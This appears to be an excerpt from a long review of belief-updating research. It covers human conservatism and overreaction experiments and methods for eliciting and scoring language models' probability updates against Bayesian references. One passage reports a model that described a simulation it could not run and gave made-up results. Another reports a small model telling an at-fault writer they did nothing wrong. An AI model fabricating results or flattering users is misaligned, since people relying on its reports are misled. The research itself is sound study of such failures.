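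*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little in response to evidence. Conservatism did not depend on the prior or on the number of chips drawn, but it was smaller when each chip was less informative. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as they should after one. He thought the main cause was difficulty combining evidence, since people seemed to understand what each chip meant on its own.

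### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Even the 1965 report contained an exception, because students' estimates were usually too extreme when the information was almost worthless. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also found that researchers were too confident that a repeat study would reproduce results from small samples.

Dale Griffin and Tversky reconciled these findings in a paper published in 1992, which Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises. They distinguish the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how credible it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. (Li and colleagues' "weight" of a belief, the number of observations it is worth, is a related idea.)

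Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Four heads in five tosses and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads, because each contains three more heads than tails. The correct posterior probability that it favours heads is 77% in both cases. But the short run is 80% heads and the long one only 59%, and people respond mainly to the proportion. Griffin and Tversky found that people were overconfident after small samples with extreme proportions and underconfident after large samples with moderate ones. Edwards had mostly used long runs of moderately informative chips, for which this account predicts conservatism.

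People also pay too little attention to the alternative hypothesis. In one of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, participants saw the results of twelve coin tosses and judged whether the coin was the type that lands heads 60% of the time. The other possible type landed heads either 50% or 25% of the time.

| Heads in 12 tosses | Correct, if the alternative is 50% | Median answer | Correct, if the alternative is 25% | Median answer |
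|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 54% | 55% | 95% | 65% |
| 8 | 64% | 66% | 99% | 70% |
| 9 | 72% | 75% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 99.9% | 90% |

Changing the alternative from 50% to 25% raised the answers by only four to ten points, when it should have raised them far more. The participants mostly judged how well the tosses fitted the 60% coin, which is only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

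People also neglect the weight of evidence outside games of chance. Griffin and Tversky had students interview a stranger for five minutes, then predict both the stranger's moves and their own in a game of cooperation and betrayal. The students were 83% confident in their predictions about the stranger but were right 68% of the time. They were 84% confident in their predictions about themselves and were right 81% of the time.

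*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured the signal strength at which overreaction turns into underreaction. The researchers told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two card decks at random, and showed them one card from it. In the simplest condition, the decks mirrored each other, so if 70% of one deck were diamonds, 70% of the other were spades. After a diamond, the correct probability that the computer had picked the mostly-diamond deck was therefore 70%. The researchers used sixteen values for the majority suit's share, from 50.5% to 95.3%.

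People moved too far when that share was below about 64% and not far enough when it was above. If a card's strength is the size of its log likelihood ratio, a simple formula fits their answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

When a card should move people from 50% to 52.5%, they treat it as about one and a half times as strong as it really is, measured in log odds. When a card should move them from 50% to 95%, they treat it as only two thirds as strong as it is and move to 88%.

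Few earlier experiments tested weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions of this kind, none with a share below 60%. They propose that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so their estimates drift towards a typical strength. In support of this explanation, participants who scored lower on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions.

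In the code review, the formula would reduce the test's likelihood ratio from 6 to about 4, so the estimate would rise from 20% to 50% instead of 60%. It would barely change the weight of the reviewer's finding. These figures are rough because the formula is based on single cards and a 50% prior.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and stock options, where nobody knows the correct posterior. They tested whether prices followed a property of Bayes' rule, that the average squared change in a credence p should equal the average fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Prices moved more than this early on, when news is only weakly informative about the final outcome, and less near the end, when news is highly informative.

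### Grether's regression

Edwards's exponent applies only to the evidence. In 1980 the economist David Grether gave the prior an exponent as well, to test whether people neglect base rates:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

With enough judgments, a regression can estimate a and b as slopes. Bayes' rule requires both to be 1. The weight that Kawada and Kellis measured in language models corresponds to a, and Imran and colleagues' slope corresponds to b.

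The table applies several values to the code review. Each column starts from the correct earlier credence, either the 20% base rate before the test or the 60% before the reviewer's finding.

| a | b | Meaning | After the test (from 20%) | After the reviewer's finding (from 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% |
| 1 | 1/2 | Under-use of the evidence | 38% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 1 | Partial neglect of the prior | 75% | 38% |
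| 0 | 1 | Replacement | 86% | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | Complete inertia | 20% | 60% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Both discounted | 55% | 46% |

The error in the last row looks small because old and new evidence point in opposite directions at both steps, so the two errors partly cancel. If a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 6 also flagged the change, the estimate should rise from 60% to 90%. Someone who discounts both terms by half would reach only 75%.

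A single answer isn't enough to determine both slopes. An estimate of 46% after the reviewer's finding fits someone who gives half weight to both the prior and the finding (a = b = 1/2), but it also fits someone who keeps the whole prior and slightly under-uses the finding (a = 1, b = 0.79). To tell them apart, a researcher could present the same finding about a change with a prior of 20%. The first person would then answer 26%, and the second would answer 13%.

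The prior and the evidence therefore have to vary independently. If every trial starts at 50%, the old log-odds are always zero, and a could have any value without affecting the answers. The single-card task of Augenblick and colleagues starts every trial at 50%, so it can't show whether people neglect their priors. The regression also can't separate the effects of the prior and the evidence if stronger evidence always comes with a higher prior.

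The evidence term must contain only new evidence. Suppose a researcher uses the estimate after the test as the prior, but enters both the test result and the reviewer's finding as the evidence. If the base rate never varies, a perfect Bayesian will have a = 0 and b = 1, because the base rate and the two findings already determine the correct answer and the intermediate estimate adds no information. The researcher would then diagnose replacement in someone who integrates perfectly. This mistake is easy to make with a chat model, which receives the whole transcript at every turn.

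Random variation can also make people appear to neglect the prior. If the prior is the person's own earlier answer and that answer is noisy, the regression will usually underestimate a. Edwards avoided this problem by telling the students how many bags of each kind there were.

A person's b varies with the strength of the evidence. The formula of Augenblick and colleagues implies a b of about 1.5 for a card that should lead to a judgment of 52.5%, and about 0.7 for one that should lead to 95%. The same people will therefore show conservatism in a study that uses only strong evidence and overreaction in one that uses only weak evidence.

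### Answering after each item

Grether's regression treats an update as a single step. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 deals with a series of items and with when people give their answers. In a simplified form of its step-by-step version, evidence for a claim closes a fraction f of the gap between the current judgment and 1. Evidence against it removes a fraction g of the current judgment:

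- evidence for: new = old + f × (1 − old)
- evidence against: new = old − g × old

With f = 1/2 and g = 2/7, the final estimate in the code review is exactly right if the test comes first. The test raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, and the reviewer's finding lowers it to 43%. If the reviewer reports first, the estimate falls from 20% to 14% and then rises to 57%. Bayes' rule gives 43% in either order.

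The last item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Bad news lowers a high judgment more than a low one, and good news raises a low judgment more than a high one. The final judgments from the two orders always differ by f × g, here 14 percentage points. Unlike Bayes' rule, the step-by-step rule has no scale on which mixed evidence adds up to the same total in any order. If all the items point the same way, the rule produces no order effect.

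When people answer only once, at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn assume that they form an impression from the first item and then make one adjustment for everything that follows. Because people don't compare each later item with a changing judgment, the recency effect disappears. When the task is short and simple, the first item tends to have the most influence because it sets the starting point. With long or complicated material, people often start updating their judgment as they read, and the recency effect returns.

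A chat in which the user asks for an estimate after every message resembles the step-by-step condition. Kawada and Kellis found that the later of two messages had more influence on models, as it does on people, but this alone does not show that the cause is the same. Hogarth and Einhorn also describe tasks in which people average each new value with their current judgment, which can lead to dilution.

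The response format matters less for how far people move their estimates overall. Edwards describes an early experiment in which students were about equally conservative whether they revised a running estimate or started afresh each time.

### Error or distrust

Edwards's explanation assumes that people accept what the experimenter tells them. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) argue in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* that people may be right to doubt it. The draws in the classic experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could tell a chip's colour by touch and choose it. In the 1965 experiment, the 24 sequences came from only eight prepared orders. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) point out that psychologists often deceive participants, and that participants know this.

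A Bayesian should update less on reports from a source that is only partly reliable. Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who thinks the experimenter reports the true colour of a random draw only 60% of the time. With 70–30 bags, the chance of a report of "red" is then 54% for a mostly red bag and 46% for a mostly blue one. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.17, equivalent to raising the original ratio to the power of 0.19. This exponent is within the range Edwards measured among students who answered in probabilities. The simulation also reproduces Phillips and Edwards's findings that conservatism is slightly weaker with 60–40 bags and stays constant as more chips are drawn.

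But a source that is right 60% of the time is barely better than a coin toss. If the participant suspects that one report in ten is wrong, the exponent is 0.78, and most of the conservatism in Edwards's data remains unexplained. Edwards also mentions an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale, in which people chose their own probabilities for the data and were still conservative. They can't have been conservative because they distrusted stated probabilities, though they might have distrusted the draws. Corner and colleagues suggest testing their account by letting participants draw the chips themselves.

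Another possibility is that people update well but avoid extreme answers, as Du Charme (1969) proposes in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*. If so, answering in odds should help, but in Edwards's follow-up it helped only partly.

Distrust can also be modeled as averaging. In *Conservative Updating*, Kovach (2021) models a conservative person's new credence as a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior, and suggests interpreting the weight on the posterior as confidence in the information. With equal weights, the reviewer's finding would lower 60% to 51%, as would Grether's formula with b = 1/2. The two rules differ more when evidence is strong. If the reviewer supplied a working attack with a likelihood ratio of 200, Grether's formula would give 95% and averaging would give 80%.

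Noor and Yang (2026) identify a more direct test in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Under Bayes' rule only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so it makes no difference whether a test flags 60% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones, or 0.6% and 0.1%. Grether's formula also gives the same answer for both. Someone who doubts the source should respond differently to the two, because a rare message gives them reason to question whether the source works as described. Noor and Yang's example is a work acquaintance who emails to ask for money, a request so unusual that it suggests a scam.

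Suppose a person is 90% sure that the test works as described and thinks there is a 10% chance that it flags 5% of all changes at random. The common flag raises their estimate from 20% to 59%, close to the correct 60%, but the rare flag raises it only to 31%. If people discount rare and common evidence equally, this kind of distrust does not explain why they discount it.

The simple distrust in Corner and colleagues' simulation can only weaken evidence, so it can't explain why people overreact to nearly uninformative cards. Noor and Yang's model can also account for overreaction, because a person may suspect that the cards come from a different, more informative process. However, an explanation that allows for both underreaction and overreaction needs independent evidence of what the person suspected.

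Conservatism can be useful even if it is an error. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, consider an opponent who knows how someone updates and offers them bets. If the correct credence is 60% but the person has jumped to 80%, the opponent can offer a bet that is attractive only to someone with a credence above 70%, and raise the stakes without limit. The opponent can't make someone lose on average this way if their credence always lies between the prior and the correct posterior. By this standard, people are safest with strong evidence, where they tend to move too little, and most exposed with weak evidence.

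## How a probability is read out of a model

Edwards's students looked less conservative when they answered in odds than when they answered in probabilities. The answer format matters for language models too, and there are more formats to choose from because a researcher can read the probabilities a model computes as well as the words it writes. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a credence from a model. An update is the difference between two elicited credences, so a distortion cancels out only if it affects both equally.

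### Asking for a number

The simplest procedure is to ask for a probability between 0 and 100 and have a program extract the number from the reply. This works with any model, including those that return only text, but the answers cluster. *Hearsay or Fact* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of five. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to a hard multiple-choice test. All four models in that experiment got fewer than half of the questions right.

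A finer reading is possible if the token probabilities are available. A model that writes "95" first assigns a probability to each possible first digit, and then to each possible second digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over these digits. If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 70% and 8 with 30%, and the second is 5 with 80% and 0 with 20%, the average is 87 + 4, or 91. (This treats the two digits as independent, which is not strictly true.)

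### Reading the probabilities of answer options

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next. If the prompt turns a claim into a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters can serve as credences. In the code review, option A could be "unsafe" and option B "safe".

Samanta and colleagues used this procedure for their coin flips. Their program adds up the probabilities of each letter's variants, such as upper and lower case, and divides by the total for all the options. If A's variants have 36%, B's have 24%, and unrelated tokens have the other 40%, the credence in A is 36/60, or 60%. When the letters together receive less than 1%, the program returns 50% and flags the reading. Without the flag, a reader could think the model's credence had moved to the middle when the model was about to write something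 else.

The procedure needs a single token for each answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) points out that next-token probabilities don't give the probability of a longer answer, such as a three-letter airport code.

Many models also favour a particular letter or position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which the small model Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical listed in four different orders. The model chose option A every time, so it was right only when A was "heat". In the other three orders, "heat" received 32% to 44% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

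The usual remedy for position bias is to rotate the options so that each one occupies every position once, and average each option's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" 70% as option A and 50% as option B. The average is 60%, and position A adds ten percentage points. Samanta and colleagues prove that rotation removes the bias completely if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of any option placed there. These amounts sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so they cancel when each option is averaged over every position. With five options, rotation takes five model calls, while testing every possible order takes 120.

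Averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not cancel a bias that multiplies the odds. Suppose position A multiplies the odds of the option listed there by 4, and the model's credence correctly rises from 50% to 95%. Before the evidence, the two orders give 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. Afterwards they give 99% and 83%, which average to only 91%. On the log-odds scale, this correct update would have a slope of 0.77, and the model would look conservative. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 95%.

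*GYROval* (2026) considers reordering the options the only workable remedy for position bias when a provider returns only text. Earlier research reviewed in *Bits or permutations* (2026) found that when a model's written answer disagrees with its first-token probabilities, the written answer is less sensitive to the order of the options. Another study in that review tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where they answered roughly 60% to 95% of questions correctly. A check on easy questions could therefore miss a bias that affects the uncertain judgments that updating studies need.

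### Sampling many answers

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. How often a model gives an answer can be very different from its credence in that answer. A model that rates a change 60% likely to be unsafe may answer "unsafe" every time, because that is the better guess. It would do the same at 90%, so the count would not show an update from 60% to 90%.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* shows that sampling a model repeatedly and asking it for a distribution can give very different results. Llama 3.3 70B gave only two different answers when asked 300 times to name one destination for a departure from Indianapolis, but a single request for a whole distribution produced 35 destinations.

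Sampling is also imprecise. If a model gives a particular answer about 60% of the time, and it is sampled 100 times before the evidence and 100 times after, the two measured shares will differ by ten points or more about one time in six through chance alone.

### Ceilings, rounding and earlier answers

Suppose a model's prior is 99.6% and it reports 100%. Supporting evidence can't raise the reported number, but opposing evidence can lower it, so in a test the model would seem to respond only to opposing evidence.

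Converting to log-odds does not help, because 100% has infinite log-odds. A researcher has to replace it with a slightly lower figure, and the choice of figure affects the result. If the model goes from 100% to 90%, replacing 100% with 99% implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/11, while replacing it with 99.9% implies a ratio of 1/111.

Rounding hides small changes anywhere on the scale. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should raise a probability from 60% to 62%, but a model that answers in multiples of 5% will give 60% both before and after the evidence.

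If the prior and the posterior come from the same conversation, the model's first answer is in its context when it gives the second. It may stick to the earlier number or count it as extra evidence, the mistake that turned 43% into 82% in the code review. Asking for the two probabilities in separate calls prevents both problems. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects probabilities and decisions in separate contexts for a similar reason: asking people about their beliefs can change what they do next.

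Separate calls only compare a model's answers to two prompts, one with the evidence and one without. To learn what the model does with a judgment it has already expressed, a researcher needs to compare its answers when it can see that judgment and when it can't.

How evidence is divided into messages can affect a model's accuracy even when the model has given no earlier answer. In Samanta and colleagues' coin task, the program filled in every earlier reply with the word "Noted." The average error of Qwen 2.5 3B was 26 percentage points when the flips arrived one per message, 15 when they arrived in groups of ten, and 18 when all 100 arrived in one message.

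### Jhang's test of single-sentence updates

Jhang measured how the wording of evidence and the format of the question affect updates. The study used 240 pairs of a photo caption and a statement about the scene. For each pair, people had written one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. Jhang tested 15 configurations of 13 models, from small open-weight models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang ran two small models locally on all 240 pairs and the other configurations on 120 of them. The prior and each posterior came from separate calls.

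The main measure is the average movement in the expected direction:

movement = ½ × (credence after the strengthening sentence − credence after the weakening sentence)

GPT-6.1 Sol's credences rose by 25.9 points after strengthening sentences and fell by 24.7 after weakening ones, an average movement of 25.3 points. The prior cancels out of this average because it is subtracted from both posteriors.

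On average, the probability moved in the right direction in all 15 configurations, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. But 5% to 25% of the sentences, depending on the configuration, moved it the wrong way. Some of this was noise. When Jhang repeated identical prompts, the answers of the two local models differed by 8 to 10 points on average, and those of GPT-6.1 Sol by about 2.

Jhang also presented the same sentences as hearsay, replacing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". This reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The study found no clear reduction for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B.

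In all seven configurations that Jhang compared on this point, hearsay produced more movement in the wrong direction than evidence presented as fact. For example, one caption described college football players in a game. Gemma 4 26B's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented it as a fact that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when someone merely said so. Simple distrust of a source, as in Corner and colleagues' simulation, should weaken evidence without reversing it. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people often use "someone said" for claims they doubt.

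In the other question format, the model gave five probability estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. This made extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) rarer in every configuration. It also reduced the movement, sometimes severely, in every configuration except Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Configuration | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
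|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The choice of average can determine whether a model's estimate appears to rise or fall. One caption showed an older woman at a computer, and the weakening sentence placed her at a counter in an Apple store. Between Gemma 4 26B's two replies, the highest-weighted estimate fell by 60 points and the weighted average fell by 17, but the unweighted average rose by 17.

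The data determine which way each update should go but not how large it should be, so Jhang does not claim that models move too much or too little. OLMo-2's shift of 6 points could be closer to the right size than its shift of 20. Fewer extreme answers do not prove better judgment either, because a model that responded less to everything would also give fewer of them.

### Spoken confidence and token probabilities

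In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce a stated confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activations just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers copied those activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. They conclude that the model automatically assesses its answer as it writes it, and retrieves this assessment when asked how confident it is.

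Kumaran and colleagues did not test updating, but their finding implies that the stored assessment can go out of date. These models process text from left to right, so the activations just after an answer can't reflect anything that comes later. If a new test result arrives, the model has to correct for the outdated assessment further on in the text.

Kumaran tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, stated their confidence, and decided in a separate call whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Kumaran calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

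Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would withhold the answer. For confidence given in words such as "highly likely", Kumaran removed the part it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer (median score 0.64) but no longer predicted whether the answer was correct (0.49).

This favours token probabilities as a measure of how well the evidence supports an answer, but only for models that answer immediately. A reasoning model has often settled on its answer before it writes the final letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 1 even if doubts came up in the reasoning. Among the reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of seven comparisons. Many providers don't offer token probabilities, so a stated number is often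 the only practical choice.

A stated probability can also omit information that the model uses. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other two. The decision would not have improved the prediction if the stated probability had contained everything the model had inferred. It is therefore worth recording decisions as well as probabilities for an agent that acts on its judgments.

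A study should use the same measure of probability before and after the model sees the evidence. Otherwise, a difference between two measures could be mistaken for an update.

### What a study should report

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) treats the elicitation format as a scientific choice. Its researchers rejected one format because the answers depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possibilities. For readers to be able to interpret the size of an update, a study should report at least:

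- the exact prompts and the rule for turning replies into credences, including the treatment of 0%, 100% and unreadable replies
- whether the prior and posterior came from separate calls and, if not, which earlier answers the model could see
- the distribution of the priors, including the share near 0% and 100%
- the typical change when the same prompt is repeated with no new evidence
- for option probabilities, the results for each order and the total probability that the options received
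- the reference posterior and its source, or a statement that only the direction of the update is known

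## Model updates compared with a known correct posterior

The surest way to get a reference posterior is to invent the world that the evidence comes from. The experimenter fixes the prior and the likelihoods, generates the evidence from them, and can then calculate the correct credence after every message. Edwards's bookbags worked this way, and so does the coin task that Samanta and colleagues built into *BayesBench*. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the outset, then after h heads in n flips the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

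(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight heads in ten flips it is 75%, and a tail on the eleventh flip lowers it to 69%.

The comparison is fair only if the model is given the formula's assumptions. *BayesBench* tells the model that the coin has an unknown bias, but not that all biases are equally likely. A prior that favors nearly fair coins could also be reasonable. If that prior is equivalent to twenty earlier flips, half of them heads, the model should answer 60% after the first ten flips instead of the formula's 75%. The prior matters less with more flips. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the model should answer 71%, compared with the formula's 75%.

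### Two measures of distance

For a coin, the error is the gap between two probabilities. With several hypotheses, researchers need a single number for the distance between the model's whole distribution and the correct one. Two measures are common, where Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |model − correct|

KL divergence = Σ correct × ln(correct / model)

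Total variation distance and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence are both zero when the two distributions match. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give a case in which only two hypotheses were still plausible. The correct posteriors were 96.7% and 3.3%, and Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. The total variation distance is the difference of 32.4 points, or 0.324. The KL divergence is

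0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357) = 0.316

Suppose instead that the model had put 99.9999% on the first hypothesis and 0.0001% on the second. The total variation distance would be only 0.033, a tenth of what it was. The KL divergence would hardly change, at 0.311, because the model would have nearly ruled out a hypothesis that has about a one in thirty chance of being true. Filbry and colleagues chose KL divergence because it penalizes this error heavily. They think a scientist does more damage by rejecting a plausible hypothesis too early than by being slow to give up one that the evidence has ruled out.

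If a model gives exactly 0% to a hypothesis that is still possible, the KL divergence is infinite. Filbry and colleagues therefore raised every probability to at least one in a million, and a different minimum would have changed the averages. Neither measure shows whether the model updated too much or too little, so a study of updating also has to report the direction of the error.

### Coins and film ratings

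*BayesBench* tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, which used coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, the smaller models updated too little and the larger models often updated too much.

The wording of the prompt might explain the overshoot. A belief that most coins are fair can't, because it would pull the answers toward 50%. Samanta and colleagues prompted the model to predict the next flip with one letter, and took the probability of that letter as the model's estimate. A model giving its best guess could put nearly all its probability on heads even if it would state a credence of 75% when asked for one. Some of the apparent overreaction may therefore come from treating a best guess as a credence.

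Samanta and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn delivery of the coin flips. In both formats, the last message included the running totals of heads and tails, so a model could have ignored the rest of the conversation. Yet the average error of Qwen 2.5 3B still depended on the number of flips per message. It was lowest with groups of ten and rose again to 22 points with groups of fifty. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to spreading very short items over many turns, rather than to conversation as such, and they saw no such effect when each message carried a complete piece of a story. The gap between the formats shrank as models got larger, but the larger models were still poorly calibrated in both.

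The film task adds a hidden cause, the user's type. Each simulated user belonged to one of four types that Samanta and colleagues derived from real film ratings. The prompt gave each type's share of users and its average rating for 50 films. The model then received one user's ratings for those films, with the titles replaced by labels, and had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating for another film.

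To predict a rating correctly, a model has to estimate how likely the user is to be of each type, then use those probabilities to weight what each type would do. Suppose that, after some ratings, a user is 80% likely to be of type A and 20% likely to be of type B. If type A gives the new film five stars 60% of the time and type B 10% of the time, the chance of five stars is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. A model can estimate the type probabilities correctly and still predict the wrong chance of five stars.

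Larger models were better at inferring the user's type but not at predicting the rating. The total variation distance for the user's type fell from 0.61 for the two smallest models to 0.45 for Llama 70B. For the predicted rating, it rose from 0.28 for Llama 3B to 0.53 for Llama 70B and 0.66 for Qwen 32B.

Part of this gap comes from the design. The reference used each type's full distribution of ratings for the new film, whereas the prompt gave only averages and left that film out so the model couldn't look up the answer. Even a perfect reasoner with the same prompt would not have matched the reference. The best-guess problem also affects ratings more than types. After many ratings, the correct posterior usually puts most of its probability on one type, so a confident guess adds little error, but the ratings that one type gives to one film remain spread over several stars.

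A second comparison partly avoids both objections because it compares each model with itself. Samanta and colleagues repeated the rating question with a hint naming the type that the model had just rated most likely. The hint added nothing the model had not already inferred, yet it improved the predictions of several models. Those models had inferred something useful about the user but had not used it in their original predictions. The gains were modest and uneven.

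### Judging people in conversation

The two remaining *BayesBench* tasks have a correct label but no correct posterior, because nobody knows the exact likelihood of a sentence in a patient's story. They can show whether a model's answer was right and whether it changed when it should not have, but not how far it should have moved.

In the medical task, a second model played a patient who exaggerated, played down or accurately reported symptoms, or who insisted on a self-diagnosis. The evaluated model rated the urgency of the case. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true reporting style. As with the films, telling a model which style it had inferred reduced the urgency errors of several mid-sized and large models. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models mistook 54% to 95% of urgent cases for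 emergencies.

The social task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The models either read the story in instalments or heard it from a simulated writer and replied as they went along. In conversation they gave a lower probability that the writer was to blame than when reading, especially in the early turns, before the most incriminating facts had come out. The larger models corrected much of this difference as the evidence accumulated, but most of the smaller ones did not.

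The bias made judgments more accurate when the writer was innocent and less accurate when the writer was at fault, so the average error barely changed for most models. An evaluation that scored only overall accuracy would have missed the bias. In one case where readers blamed the writer, Llama 3B told the apologetic writer that they had done nothing wrong, and the model based its later judgments on text that included this reassurance.

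### Reasoning and code

Models without reasoning have to produce each probability in a few tokens. Filbry and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in two games of discovery, in which the model updates its credences and chooses what to find out next.

ProteinWorld is a set of invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments that measure hidden properties. The prompt states the prior, the distribution of every property in every class, and how each experiment's result depends on the properties. Because the model is given all of this, any error lies in the calculation. The other game is 20 Questions with animals. No one can list the likelihoods for every animal and every question, so the reference comes from the model's own answers about single questions. Comparing the model with this reference measures consistency rather than accuracy.

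Filbry and colleagues measured the quality of the model's updates by comparing them with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence the model had collected. To measure how much worse the model did in practice, they also let a Bayesian program choose its own experiments, then compared the final probabilities that the program and the model gave to the true answer.

Five open-weight models without reasoning diverged from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. By the end of both games, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points below the Bayesian program's. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability. In the two-hypothesis example above, for instance, the evidence favoured the first protein by a likelihood ratio of about 29, but Gemma's answer corresponds to a ratio of 1.8, which is the correct ratio raised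 to the power of 0.17. This is about as conservative as the students who gave Edwards their answers in probabilities.

With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B got the posterior exactly right, at 96.7% and 3.3%. It listed the hypotheses, calculated the likelihood of the result under each, multiplied by the prior and normalised. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the three models that could reason had KL divergences close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's final performance. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that ran out of space. The models also used thousands of tokens to recheck correct results, which would take a lot of compute over a long series of updates. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

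In the hard version, the properties depend on one another in a way that leaves no formula for the likelihoods, so the practical method is to simulate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, identified this method without being told. Without code access, it described a simulation it could not run and reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues instructed it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each class and ruled out two proteins completely. With a Python environment, it wrote a correct simulation. The table shows one case, with both distances calculated from the rounded probabilities.

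| | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.07 | 4.89 | 0.00 |

The invented simulation is the worse failure by total variation distance, but the answer with the zeros is worse by KL divergence. This is because the model gave zero probability to two proteins that together were 42% likely, and no later experiment could raise a probability of zero.

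Some developers prompt the model for one likelihood at a time and use software to combine the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues compared such a system with a plain prompt in 20 Questions, and three recent open-weight models did about as well with the plain prompt.

### Coherence within and across conversations

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' answers obeyed the basic rules of probability, because probabilities that contradict one another can't be a posterior. They used 30 sets of questions about future events. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, a stricter claim should not be more probable than a looser one, and two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability.

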